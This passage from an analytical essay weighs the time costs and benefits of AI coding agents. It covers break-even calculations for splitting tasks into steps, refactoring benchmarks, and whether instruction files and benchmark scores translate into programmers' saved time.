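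The break-even calculation shows why splitting a job into steps might help. At a success rate of 1/3, the invented legacy change takes 60 minutes with or without an assistant. Suppose the programmer splits it into three equal steps and spends 4 minutes asking for each step, 7 reviewing it and 5 on each correction. Asking and reviewing then take 33 minutes, compared with 30 for the undivided job. If each step succeeds about 69% of the time, the chance that all three succeed is still 1/3, and the programmer needs an average of about 0.44 corrections per step. Those corrections take under 7 minutes in total, so the whole job takes about 40 minutes.

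This example overstates the benefit of splitting, because a programmer who finds one fault in the large version would fix only that part. Splitting doesn't prevent duplication, since the agents in RepoReuse kept reimplementing existing logic even though each turn was small.

### Separate refactoring passes

In a refactoring pass, the agent finds and cleans up repeated or tangled code, a task that feature requests omit. This should help most with the duplication that agents leave behind, but there is little evidence on that.

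*Agentic Refactoring* (2025), a study of agents' changes to open-source projects, describes refactorings that make names clearer and style more uniform but hardly affect structural measures. These changes still have some value, since poor names are a common complaint. Voria and colleagues cite work in which agents' refactoring measurably improved code structure.

Coding agents often fail at harder refactoring. Kadam's survey of benchmarks includes SWE-Refactor, a set of 1,099 changes to Java code, on which a Codex agent succeeded at 39.4% of the compound refactorings. At that rate, the formula for E gives about one and a half corrections per attempt. In another benchmark, SWE-NFI, at most 70% of agents' valid outputs improved the code and kept the program working as before.

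None of these figures measures whether duplication falls. In SlopCodeBench, telling agents to refactor at every step did not stop copied and wasteful code from building up. A proper test would have agents build several features and then do a separate cleanup pass, counting the clones before and after that pass. It would also need to count wrong merges, such as combining the invoice and refund calculations when their tax rates differ on purpose.

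### Scores and minutes

These tests measured warnings, judges' ratings, test results or machine costs, not programmers' time. Best-of-4 reduced Opus 5.5's warnings by 28% compared with a single answer, but that saves no time for a reviewer who would have ignored those warnings. The extra cost of instruction files is small compared with the cost of a programmer's time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, files written by developers raised the average cost of a task in their own projects from $1.15 to $1.30. At the $150 an hour that METR first paid its developers, the extra 15 cents would pay for less than four seconds of work.

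Success rates also don't measure the time an instruction file saves people in explaining tasks, which can be its main benefit. In the benchmarks, every agent received a complete task description, so there was no explaining time to save. If a file took two hours to write and halved the 10 minutes of explaining in the legacy example, it would make up that time after 24 changes, even if the agent succeeded no more often. Researchers could measure the actual saving with a trial like METR's in which every developer uses AI and jobs are randomly assigned to come with or without an instruction file.
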